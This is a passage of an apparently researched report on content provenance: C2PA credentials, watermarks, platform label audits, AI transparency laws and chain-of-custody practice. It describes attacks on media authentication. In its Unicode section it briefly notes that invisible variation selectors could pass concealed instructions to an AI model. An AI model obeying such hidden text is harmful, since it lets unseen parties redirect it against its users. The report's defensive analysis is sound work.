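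Both high-confidence routes require an exact hash match, which limits how much a watermark can recover. If a website removes the credential from the consultancy's picture but leaves the rest of the file alone, the watermark leads to the stored record and the hashes match. If the site also compresses the picture, the hashes differ and confidence drops to low, even though a person would see no change.

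Fingerprints don't reach high confidence because they tolerate small edits. An edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint, and two quite different pictures can share one. Attackers can also adjust a picture to cause a false match or avoid a true one. A person therefore has to compare the likely matches, which makes the method expensive at scale. Young and colleagues still recommend it for forensic investigations. When a fingerprint leads to a stored credential whose ordinary hash also matches the file, they call the file only a "possible match". This seems overcautious, since an exact match should identify the file however the software found the record.

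Watermark detection is probabilistic, so a decoder will sometimes miss a watermark or find one that isn't there. The Microsoft report cites research in which watermarks were removed almost completely with little damage to the picture or sound, and notes that anyone who learns how a watermark works may be able to forge it. The researchers expect that attackers with a state's resources could defeat all three methods.

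They suggest that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies give the weaker signals to investigators. This would protect people from trusting a doubtful match, but it would also hide useful evidence. A compressed picture with an AI generator's watermark quite probably came from that generator, even if nobody can prove it is an exact copy. A reader who wants to know only whether AI was involved might prefer to see the weaker signal with a clear warning.

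### How an accurate record can mislead

Some attacks exploit how people interpret the results rather than breaking the cryptography. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attack for making real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

An authentic photograph can be discredited with a trivial edit. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail, and the tool records that it altered part of the picture. If a website reduces this record to the label "AI-modified", people who dislike what the photograph shows have a reason to dismiss it. The credential is accurate, but the label leaves out the extent of the edit, much as a summary can leave out the word "unchecked". Young and colleagues suggest showing the edited area and, where possible, a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

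The opposite attack gives a synthetic picture a false record of coming from a camera. The attacker needs a trusted signature for a false statement, which is easier to get on some machines than on others. On a company's servers, the people who run the signing system usually want it to work properly. On a personal computer, the owner can change almost any program, including the one that writes the assertions. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the private key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using it. Modern phones offer better protection, and cameras vary.

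Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can reflect how secure the signing device or program is. That would let a viewer treat a signature from a well-protected server differently from one made on a laptop. As of January 2026, though, there was no guidance on how websites should show the difference, so they could easily leave it out.

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves that whoever controlled a particular private key signed the record, and that neither the record nor the file has changed since. If the certificate is on a trust list, it also shows which organisation or product the key belongs to. It doesn't prove that the record was accurate when signed, or that the file's content is true. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

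A file can have a valid signature and still have a false history, as happened with Nikon's Z6III camera. Nikon (2025) announced an authenticity service for the camera on 27 August. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack had used a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The camera produced the signature itself, and Horshack didn't alter the file after signing.

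Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. This was probably the only safe response, but it left photographers who had done nothing wrong unable to use their credentials as proof. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

Revoking the certificates didn't fully solve the problem either. When PetaPixel reported on the case in September 2025, the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. The pictures failed when that check was switched on. The file doesn't record whether its certificate has since been revoked, so a reader learns that Nikon has revoked it only if the software looks it up. A verification record would have the same problem whenever somebody later found that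 a check was wrong.

The flaw was in one camera's software, not in hashing or signing, and manufacturers can fix such flaws. But any record that a camera took a picture depends on the camera working as intended. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

A credential could in principle state that somebody had checked a fact, but C2PA's guide to labelling AI content describes no field for this. The closest is "humanOversightLevel", part of an optional assertion about the AI model. The guide's example value, "prompt_guided", describes how much a person took part in making the content, not whether anyone checked it. The designer could spend a day refining prompts without finding out whether work on any building site had stopped, and an expert could check a chart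 that software had produced with no human involvement.

The standard allows organisations to add their own assertions, and C2PA describes credentials as a place to store the results of fact-checking. The consultancy could sign an assertion that its chief economist had compared the picture's caption with the official table on 3 March. The signature would protect the statement from tampering, but other organisations' software couldn't interpret the private field until the organisations agreed on a common format for records about single claims.

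According to C2PA, a reader who knows a publisher can use its credential to confirm that a file came from it and that nobody manipulated it. A newsroom's signature is weak evidence that an editor approved the content, though readers may assume otherwise. Most of the books on a reading list that carried the *Chicago Sun-Times* name didn't exist, but a credential on that supplement would still have been valid.

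The main signature on a credential often belongs to the camera or program that wrote it. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, an extension to the standard, lets a named person or organisation add a separate signature covering a specific list of assertions. For example, a newsroom could use it to vouch only for the date and place of a photograph.

### Why text is the hard case

Most of the unchecked claims in earlier sections were text, and credentials help least with text. A PDF can hold a credential, which can even identify the paragraphs that AI wrote. In the housing report, it might mark paragraphs three to five of the first section, which include the 12% fall in permits. But the ministry's official copies one sentence into a new document instead of republishing the PDF, and the credential isn't copied with it.

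Plain text has no separate place to store a credential, so attaching one to the words themselves is difficult. C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3, published in January 2026. The method uses variation selectors, which are invisible characters that normally choose between two forms of the character before them, such as a plain and a colourful version of a symbol. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that there are 256 of these characters, one for each value a byte can take, so software can write a whole credential as invisible text with one character per byte. A 5,000-byte credential would add 5,000 invisible characters to a document, even if the visible text was only "Permits fell 12%".

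Version 2.4 defines three ways of attaching a credential to text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, which describes a software library. A program can put the record in invisible characters, in a comment block like those in computer code, or in the HTML of a web page. The library's developers say the invisible characters survive copying and pasting.

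That should help when somebody copies a whole document, but it does little for a single sentence. The official may not select the invisible characters. Even if the official does copy them, the hash in the credential covers the original document, so it won't match a sentence taken from it. Software could instead keep the credential in an online repository, which C2PA suggests for formats that can't hold one, but the hash would still no longer match after an ordinary edit.

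The people who maintain Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, have also objected to the invisible characters. Constable and Hadley, writing for Unicode's technical committee, argue that C2PA's method uses valid characters in a way Unicode's rules don't allow. They suspect that Europe's new labelling law created some of the urgency behind the method. The committee discussed the method's fragility and security, and recommended that the Unicode Consortium set up a formal liaison with C2PA.

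In March 2026, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposed a stricter rule. Software would display misplaced selectors as missing characters, usually empty boxes, so that nobody could use them to hide information from readers or pass concealed instructions to an AI model. A program that followed this rule would show the 5,000-byte credential as thousands of boxes after a three-word sentence. The draft release notes for *Unicode 18.0.0* (Unicode Consortium, 2026), planned for September, list new definitions and requirements for these characters. C2PA's method for plain text therefore depends on characters that the Unicode standard is starting to restrict for such uses.

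A watermark in the wording would avoid invisible characters. A model can use certain words slightly more often than it otherwise would, which leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can find. But Young and colleagues report that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing, by hand or with a tool, and that they work less well on short passages.

Paraphrasing can be used to attack a watermark, but in a pipeline it is part of the normal work. A summarising agent rewords and shortens the research agent's note, and the analyst then does the same to the summary. Each step weakens the watermark, though nobody is trying to remove it. By the time the claim has shrunk to "permits fell 12%", it has too few words to hold a detectable watermark. Even a watermark that survived would show only that AI had written the sentence, and the ministry would still have to find out whether anyone had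 checked the figure.

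## What happens to content credentials when files are shared

When the designer sends out the cover picture for the housing report, the file includes a content credential, a signed history of how AI made the picture and what the designer changed. The consultancy posts the picture on a social network, and the ministry's official saves a copy from there. That copy will probably have no credential, even though a whole file should keep its history more easily than a sentence copied out of a PDF. The network may not have disclosed that AI was involved, either.

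### How a file loses its record

Social networks usually decode an uploaded picture, shrink and compress it, and write new files to suit phones and larger screens. The credential is stored separately from the image data in the original file, so the new files lack it unless a developer has programmed the software to copy it.

Copying the credential wouldn't be enough, because the compressed file would no longer match the hash in it. To pass on a valid history, the network would have to sign a new credential for the compressed version, as an editing program does.

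Content credentials are also lost outside social networks, when someone takes a screenshot of a picture or converts it to another format with a tool that doesn't support the standard.

Some people and companies remove metadata on purpose, to make files smaller or because it can reveal where someone took a picture. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. If she later sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, the file's C2PA record might identify her. She would be safer if the software that received her footage deleted all the metadata.

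*Digital Provenance*, a review of the technology by the consultancy Rubinlake, says the standard allows people to redact parts of a record. If the filmmaker knew her name was in the record, she could therefore remove it and leave the rest.

Even organisations that want to keep content credentials have had trouble doing so. Schellmann and Kshirsagar describe an event where an engineer at a North American newsroom said that its photo-import software removed credentials until the newsroom persuaded the supplier to fix it. The newsroom then also had problems with its content management system, the program in which staff prepare and publish articles. Rubinlake cites a June 2026 test of nine major platforms in which only three took in signed files automatically. The other six had problems with file-transfer limits, moderation steps, or old publishing systems that remove metadata.

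### What platforms do with the record

A platform that receives a picture with signed content credentials can keep them, use them to make a label and then discard them, or ignore them. The choice matters most to people who later see the picture elsewhere.

| What the platform does | What its own viewers can see | What a person who saves the file can check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a valid record | The picture's history, if the platform displays it | Who signed the record, and what it lists |
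| Reads the record, adds a label and discards the record | A label such as "AI info" | Nothing |
| Ignores the record and discards it | Nothing | Nothing |

A label is a poor substitute for the record. "AI info" on the housing picture wouldn't show viewers which generator made it or what a person did to it afterwards, and the label isn't included when somebody downloads the file.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the video's credential included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". It then posted the video to eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, with the label "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. The label didn't mention AI.

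The Post tested one clip from one generator, which is too little to establish a failure rate. But it looked for the record itself after the upload, while most audits have only counted labels. The result is also awkward for the industry, because Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several large platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

A platform that shows no label may still have read the record. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told the publication Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In that case the company knows that a picture came from an AI generator but doesn't tell viewers.

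Some evidence about pictures outside social networks comes from Metawatch, a project of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry. Metawatch downloads pictures from websites and checks them for credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that, up to 1 July 2026, 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22%) had a credential. Thirteen of the credentials were valid. One had an expired certificate, and the other was in a file that had been changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when the networks that deliver web pages re-encode pictures.

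Four of the 15 pictures with credentials came from IPTC's own website, so the share elsewhere is even lower. Metawatch can't show how many of the other 6,830 once had a credential. Most probably never did, since few cameras and programs add them. The figure therefore shows how rarely readers will find a credential on a published picture, but not how often websites remove them.

### How often platforms label AI images

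Indicator, which investigates digital deception, has carried out two audits of how platforms label AI-made content. For the first, published in October 2025, its reporters spent three weeks posting AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The companies that responded didn't dispute the findings.

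For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 new images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved. All the companies had promised to label synthetic content. Indicator used well-known generators and didn't try to hide where the files came from.

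IPTC attributes many of the March failures to mismatched formats. OpenAI and Google use a C2PA credential to record that AI made a picture, but they use different versions of the standard, and Google's records are more complex. Meta uses the same vocabulary but puts it in an older kind of photo metadata, without a C2PA credential. Each platform looks for only some of these formats.

| Platform | Reads OpenAI's C2PA record | Reads Google's C2PA record | Reads Meta's photo metadata |
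|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | No | No | Yes, for some images |

The pattern accounts for the tie between LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had the highest score at 67%. If each company's tools made a third of the test files, a platform that read two of the three formats perfectly would label that share. On the same assumption, Instagram could have labelled about 35 of its 105 images by reading only Meta's metadata, so its score of 15 needs a further explanation. Indicator found that results also varied with the device used for the upload, so some records may disappear before a file reaches the platform.

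IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata, though it has an interest in this advice because one of the two formats is its own. Writing both looks like an easy improvement, and judging by the March results, it would probably help most with Meta's images, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all failed to recognise.

Companies can also improve the formats quickly when they choose to. In the Post's test, neither LinkedIn nor Pinterest labelled the Sora clip. About five months later, both labelled everything in Indicator's sample that came from OpenAI's models, and so did YouTube. Indicator's audit doesn't show whether any of them had also started keeping the credential, because a platform can label a picture correctly and still give people who save it a file without the credential.

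Platforms have continued to change their methods since March. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). In November, X was testing automatic labels for posts that may be AI-generated, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*. Software that recognises AI images from their appearance doesn't need a credential, but the Post describes such tools as unreliable.

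Instagram has instead put more of the responsibility for labeling on the people who post, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026). The label again depends on voluntary honesty, even though Schilke and Reimann found that people are trusted less when they disclose their use of AI.

### What a missing label tells a viewer

The audits make it possible to estimate how much a viewer should read into the absence of a label. Let π be the share of images on a platform that AI made, s the share of those that the platform labels, and f the share of real images that it labels by mistake. The chance that an unlabelled image came from AI is then

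π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

Suppose half of all images are AI-made and no real image gets a label, so that π = 0.5 and f = 0. On Instagram, where s was 15/105, the chance that an unlabeled image is AI-made is 0.429 / (0.429 + 0.5), or 46%. This is close to the initial 50%, so the missing label gives the viewer almost no information. On LinkedIn, the same calculation gives 25%. The next table adds the other platforms and a case in which only one image in ten is AI-made.

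| Platform | Share of AI content labelled | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made, if 50% of all images are | The same chance if 10% of all images are |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 25% | 4% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 33% | 5% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 40% | 7% |
| Instagram | 14% | 46% | 9% |

The low figures in the last column come mostly from the assumption that AI images are rare. Even on Instagram, a missing label lowers the chance that an image is AI-made only from 10% to 9%. If half of all images were AI-made, a platform would have to label about 95% of the AI-made ones for a missing label to lower that chance to 5%.

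These estimates are probably too favourable to the platforms. Indicator used generators from large companies that have promised to mark their output, but a person who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark. The Post noted that even Sora had a version for software developers that added neither a visible watermark nor a credential. However, some platforms may have improved since March, which would bias the estimates against them.

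The assumption that real images never get a label is doubtful too. In September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* reported that Instagram was putting its AI label on photographs whose backgrounds people had removed with Canva, a popular design program, while missing AI-generated images. These are users' complaints, so they don't give a rate. If Instagram mislabelled 5% of real images and half of all images were AI-made, the chance that an unlabelled image came from AI would rise only from 46% to 47%. But the chance that a labelled image was AI-made would fall from 100% to 74%, because the label would appear on five of every 100 real images and only about 14 of every 100 AI-made ones.

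### Whether partial labelling makes other content look real

Viewers don't do this arithmetic and may trust an unlabelled picture far more than they should. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in connection with the March audit that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on trust online.

The best-known experiments on this question concern fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. In the first study (5,271 participants), the warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But participants who saw some warnings rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than did a comparison group that saw no warnings. A second study (1,568 participants) found the same pattern in decisions about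 which headlines to share.

This reaction is partly reasonable. If fact-checkers catch some false headlines, the remaining ones are slightly more likely to be true, just as a missing Instagram label lowers the chance that a post is AI-generated from 50% to 46%. People go wrong when they adjust by more than the label's track record justifies, which most of them have no way of knowing.

The second study also tested a remedy, which was to mark some true headlines as verified. The extra trust in unmarked headlines disappeared and even reversed slightly. The researchers reasoned that an unmarked headline had previously been ambiguous, because it might have passed a check or never had one. With both kinds of mark in use, people could tell that an unmarked headline hadn't been checked.

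A missing AI label on a picture is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the platform found a camera's credential, found no record, or found a record in a format it doesn't read. A short notice such as "no information about origin" would separate these cases, but it would currently have to appear on nearly every picture, and people might soon stop noticing it. The effect may also differ in size, because a warning that a headline is false is a stronger message than a label saying that AI made a picture. The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage which found that AI labels succeed in telling people that the labelled content is fake.

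Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself reduce trust in a picture. If people come to expect a camera's signature on real photographs, they may suspect a real one that lost its signature in an ordinary upload. The same loss of metadata could lead somebody who looks for AI labels to mistake an AI picture for a real photograph.

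### Whether supporters promise too much

RAND, a research institute that advises governments, criticised the larger hopes for this technology in its commentary *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. The consultancy Rubinlake cites the commentary's warning against overpromising what provenance systems can do for security. Rubinlake tells its own clients to write down what provenance does and doesn't prove, and not to treat a credential as a deepfake detector or "truth engine".

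The audits support that warning, since a signature protects nobody once a platform has deleted it. Golaszewski and co-authors at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and elsewhere go further and criticize the design itself, concluding that the current specifications don't achieve the security goals claimed for them. If they are right, getting every platform to keep the records could make matters worse for a while, because more people would rely on records that attackers can misuse.

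Supporters of the standard mostly answer such criticism by pointing to work in progress. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the system should earn confidence through "verifiable behavior" rather than claims about its usefulness, and presents C2PA's product-testing programme as the way to do this. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* accepts that the value of these signals depends on how companies adopt and govern them as well as on the technology.

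Supporters also propose combining the record with a watermark or fingerprint that leads back to a stored copy if the record is removed. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies described this combination, "Durable Content Credentials", in their January 2025 guidance, *Content Credentials*. It should make some removed records recoverable, but the viewer needs a tool that can read the watermark. OpenAI was not sharing its detector for Sora's hidden marks when the Post ran its test in October 2025.

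Supporters and critics are partly judging different things. Product tests can reduce failures like the one in Nikon's camera, but they can't make a social network keep a good record it receives. The critics have the stronger argument about what viewers can rely on today, because the supporters' case depends on platforms behaving differently than they did in the audits.

### What the law requires

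Governments have begun to replace companies' voluntary commitments with legal requirements. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that the March results showed that these commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, whether text, images, audio or video, in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 have had to comply from the start, while older ones had until 2 December 2026. The generators in Indicator's audits belonged to the older group, so those results can't show whether the duty works.

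Organisations that use AI have had a separate duty since 2 August to label deepfakes and some published text. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg. It adds that nobody has to label content published before the duties began.

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for complying with the rules. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for companies showing that they have met their obligations (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Masnick says the rules have already forced Anthropic to add watermarks to AI-generated text, and objects that a mark meaning only "some AI was used" treats a person writing in a second language like someone trying to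 deceive.

Article 50 is aimed at companies that make or use AI. A social network does neither when it compresses somebody else's picture and loses its credential. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, addresses this gap more directly. From 2027, it bars large platforms from stripping provenance data that complies with recognised standards, according to AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label*. The Post adds that they must make information about whether AI generated or altered content "conspicuously available". Together, these provisions would require platforms to keep the record and display it, as in the first row of the earlier table. Copying the old credential onto a compressed file might satisfy the ban on stripping, but viewers would benefit only if platforms also signed new records.

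China's 2025 rules require both visible and technical labels on certain AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to Veridian Software's *AI Transparency Is Becoming Law. Provenance Is the Bigger Opportunity*. Rijo reports in *AI disclosure label* (2026) that labels had become compulsory for some advertisements in India, China, the EU and New York by November 2026.

Most of these laws concern origin, but the European rule on text also depends on whether someone has checked it. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest normally have to disclose that AI produced it. The Act exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, provided somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The ministry could therefore print an AI-written paragraph about building permits without a label once an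 official had reviewed it. Article 50 doesn't require the ministry to tell readers whether that official compared the 12% with the statistics office's table or only corrected the grammar.

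## Chain-of-custody records in courts, policing, medicine, software and news

Courts expect a much fuller history of an object offered as evidence than the AI Act requires for a reviewed text. This history, called a chain of custody, is a continuous record of who held the object, when, and what they did to it. Police forces, hospitals, software projects and publishers have begun to keep parts of such a record for work that AI helped produce.

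### What a custody log must show

Suppose police seize a bag of white powder, and a year later a prosecutor produces a bag of white powder at the trial. Nobody can tell by looking whether it is the same bag. For fungible items, meaning those that look like others of their kind, the New York Court of Appeals accepts a chain in which everyone who handled the item identifies it and testifies to its custody and unchanged condition. The log supporting that testimony needs to record a name, a time and a reason for every transfer, along with any change to the item, such as a chemist opening and resealing the bag.

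Courts require a less detailed chain of custody when an object is hard to confuse with another, like a gun with a serial number. According to UNC School of Government's *Real Evidence*, North Carolina requires a detailed chain only if an item isn't readily identifiable, or if it is easy to alter and there is reason to believe somebody altered it. A sentence such as "permits fell 12%" is hard to identify and easy to alter, because one copy looks like any other and an editor can change it without leaving a mark.

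A gap in the chain doesn't automatically keep an item out of court. Michigan Courts' *Admission of Physical Evidence*, part of a handbook for judges, explains that once a party has laid a proper foundation, remaining gaps affect only the item's weight, or how far the judge or jury should rely on it. In a decision on FindLaw, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumes that police did not tamper with an item in their custody unless there is evidence that they did.

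The idea of weight suits AI work well. If one step in a figure's history is missing, a reader should rely on the figure less but needn't discard it. To do this, the reader must be able to see the gap. In court, the opposing lawyer can ask about it. The presumption in favour of whoever held the item is a poor fit for AI work, because Hu found that models often drop the word "unverified".

### How hashes support the log

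An investigator who copies a laptop's drive can compute a hash of the original, record it with the time, and compare it with the hash of the copy. Anyone who receives the copy later can compute its hash again. If that hash matches the recorded one, the contents haven't changed since the investigator's calculation, even if the log doesn't show who had the copy for part of that time. A match doesn't show who read the data in the meantime, or whether somebody altered the drive before the investigator arrived.

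US federal courts accept written proof of this kind. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it says it is. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* describes two later provisions that let a qualified person supply that evidence in a certificate, so no witness has to appear just to authenticate the item. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as a server's log of visits. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file.

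Under the official note to Rule 902(14), quoted in X1's *New Federal Rule of Evidence to Directly Impact Computer Forensics*, matching hashes reliably show that a copy is exact. An expert can also certify that the hashes differ, according to *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)*.

This method is designed for items that should stay the same, but agents in a pipeline are meant to rewrite them. The research agent's note, the summary and the analyst's memo all have different hashes, and the hashes don't show that one document came from another. A useful log would have to link the hash of what each agent received to the hash of what it produced. Some software projects already do this when they build programs.

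### Why an intact chain doesn't make an item true

A chain of custody shows that an item is unaltered and accounted for. Like a content credential, it doesn't show that the contents are true. A certified copy of the trade association's web page would match the page exactly even if the association had miscounted the permits.

The wording of the federal evidence rules makes it easy to confuse authentication with reliability. Rule 902(13), in the text reproduced by the Colorado Judicial Branch, refers to a system that "produces an accurate result". Rule 901(b)(9) has similar wording, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses the criticism that the rule conflates the two. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee that drafts changes to these rules points out that a certificate under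 Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability, so an opponent can still object that the output is wrong.

The committee has tried to fill this gap for AI with a new Rule 707. Expert witnesses already have to meet a reliability test under Rule 702, but that rule may not apply if a party offers AI output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Rule 707 would require the party to show that the output is based on sufficient data and produced by reliable methods, just as it would have to if a human expert had given the same opinion.

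The proposed rule is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. After reading the comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, because existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing"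 the project. Even if the committee revives it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

The latest draft is still a useful guide to what judges might ask. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone has tested the system in conditions similar to the case, whether independent evaluators can examine it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether somebody can reproduce its output. The last two are custody questions, and they matter to reliability because nobody can test how a result came about if the system has deleted the record.

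The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to present evidence supporting the allegation. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets. Few judges seem to need the rule so far, as only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

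### How five fields record AI's part in the work

Outside the courts, record keepers care about different risks, so they record different things. The table compares California's rules for police reports, a draft standard for medical records, the Linux kernel project's practice (the kernel is the core of a widely used operating system), a format for exchanging news, and the 2027 rules of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

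| Field | Is the AI draft kept? | Is the AI part marked? | Who signs, and what does that assert? | Does the status travel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports | Yes, as long as the final report | The report as a whole | The officer, that the facts are true | The notice does, but the draft is a separate document |
| Medical records | Depends on the system | Yes, down to single fields | A separate record can name a human verifier | The AI label does, but the verifier's name may not |
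| Linux kernel code | Not normally | Each change as a whole | The contributor, that they may submit the code | Yes, within the project's history |
| News items | Depends on the newsroom | Yes, if the publisher fills in the fields | The publisher, if it signs, that the item came from it | Only to systems that read the format |
| STOC papers | Not required | Substantive use, described in the paper | No formal signature, but named authors take responsibility | The disclosure does, but the authors' video does not |

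#### Police reports

Draft One, a tool sold by the body camera maker Axon, writes the first draft of a police report from a camera's audio. EFF, a digital rights group, says such products are deliberately built to obscure which parts AI wrote. If an officer's testimony later contradicts the report, a defence lawyer without the AI's draft can't tell whether the officer changed the story or missed a mistake by the software. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI's help, partly because officers might certify errors they had missed.

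California's SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, regulates police reports written with AI. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, each report must name every AI program the officer used and state prominently, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

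The police agency has to keep the first AI draft as long as it keeps the official report. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any associated footage, and the draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement. EFF values the draft because judges, defence lawyers and auditors can compare it with the final report and see who wrote what.

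That comparison shows where the text came from but gives much less evidence of whether anyone checked it. If the draft states that a suspect ran and the final report repeats it, the officer may have replayed the footage or may have skimmed the page, since checking an accurate sentence doesn't change it. The officer's signature has one advantage over an editor's, because the officer was usually at the scene and can compare the draft with memory. But a fluent draft might influence that memory, so the footage would be a better standard.

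#### Medical records

HL7, a standards organisation, publishes FHIR, a format that hospitals and clinics use to exchange health records. A FHIR record consists of units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a diagnosis. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires every resource that AI influenced to have a label with the code AIAST, which stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The label can also apply to part of a resource. In one of HL7's examples, it marks only the conclusion of a diagnostic report.

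More detail goes into a separate resource, Provenance, which can name the AI system that wrote a laboratory observation and the person who reviewed it. But HL7 notes that Provenance isn't necessarily recorded for everything AI influences, while the label is always present and needs no additional query. The AI label is therefore more likely to reach the next hospital than the evidence of human review. Losing that evidence is safer than losing the label, because a doctor who sees the label and no named reviewer will treat the result as unchecked, which takes extra time but doesn't create false confidence.

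FHIR's resource for diagnoses also has a verification-status field, which predates the AI guide. Its values are "unconfirmed", "provisional", "differential" (one of several possibilities), "confirmed", "refuted" and "entered in error". An AI-suggested diagnosis could begin as "provisional" and become "confirmed" after a test, while keeping its AI label. The record would then keep the diagnosis's origin separate from its verification status, as it should. The standard also forbids software to ignore this field when processing a diagnosis, because a refuted diagnosis could otherwise look like a current one.

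However, the field is optional, and "confirmed" doesn't show who confirmed the diagnosis or how. The field is also attached to the structured diagnosis, not to every sentence that mentions the diagnosis. If a doctor or an AI model writes "patient has pneumonia" in a letter, the reader may never see that the diagnosis was marked "provisional" in the record.

#### Software

Programmers store each change to a project as a commit, with a message that can end in labelled lines called tags. Under the Linux kernel's guidance, contributors should disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model. AI agents must not add a "Signed-off-by" tag, because only a person can make the legal certification it represents. The person signing certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, not that the code works.

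Kernel developers use other tags to record checks. "Tested-by" means the named person successfully tested the change in some environment, and "Reviewed-by" means they examined it and believe it is sound, without guaranteeing that it will work in every situation. Readers can see separately who contributed a change, whether AI helped, and who checked it and how. But a tag is only text, so someone can add one without doing the work, and anyone who copies the code into another project can leave the tags behind.

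Build attestations record a later step, in which a computer turns source code into a program that people can run. An attestation in the in-toto format is a signed statement about a file identified by its hash. SLSA, a set of security levels for software, defines an attestation that lists the source code, the other components, the build instructions and the service that ran them. The record has the form

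hash of the input → what was done, and by which service → hash of the output.

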